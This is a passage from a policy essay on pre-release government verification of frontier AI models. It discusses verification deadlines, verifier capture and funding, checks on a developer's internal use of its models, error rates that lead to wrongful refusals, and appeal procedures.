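Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day wait for verification uses up a quarter of it. The wait also keeps a good model from people who would use it to defend their systems. A verifier can shorten the wait by testing alongside the developer before the model is finished.

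The law would also need to state what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. Automatic release would reward a developer that was slow to hand over evidence, while automatic refusal would let a slow verifier block a model indefinitely. Hosted access for a limited group would be a reasonable compromise, since it gives the verifier more evidence and the developer some revenue.

A verifier may be captured, meaning that it becomes too close to the companies or the government. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule would not have helped much in Gujarat, where auditors risked losing the next year's work if they reported an unfavorable result.

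A public body may lack independence and money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI, which the government had renamed CAISSI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing research. Two former officials said the government had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence, but critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, though Sexton puts it at $15 million and wants at least $100 million. A centre that small would depend heavily on developers for staff time and computing power.

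Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder to refuse access for political reasons. It would do less to prevent politically motivated decisions to grant access, because the judge would hear a case only if the Commerce Department brought one.

**Use inside the company.** A check before public release comes too late to prevent harm that occurs while the developer tests the model or uses it for research. The June executive order provides for government access in the 30 days before release to trusted partners, but even by then the company's staff may have used the model for months. Ball therefore wants verifiers to examine how a company governs its internal systems. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary act during development, but this works only if a verifier is already inside the company when the danger appears.

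Earlier checks would need a different trigger. The developer could notify the verifier before giving a new model access to the company's code, its other systems or the internet. Developers create many experimental models, so the rule should exempt those with little capability or no such access. Otherwise, verifiers would spend most of their time on models that nobody planned to use.

If one frontier model in 20 is dangerous, a verifier with the usual error rates will wrongly refuse about three safe models for every dangerous one it stops. Officials may also lean towards refusal because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster but would seldom notice the benefits lost when they blocked a safe one.

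Anthropic's draft bill would reduce wrong refusals by requiring evidence of an imminent and very large risk, but this requirement could also let dangerous models through. For example, a model that would be harmful only if someone stole its weights may pose no imminent risk on the day of the check, even though the weights could be stolen a week later.

Sexton proposes that refusals expire and be reversible wherever possible. A verifier could give the developer written reasons within a few days, let it correct the fault, and have a second team repeat the disputed test. A hosted model could stay available to a limited group during the appeal, but the developer should wait until the appeal is over before releasing weights.
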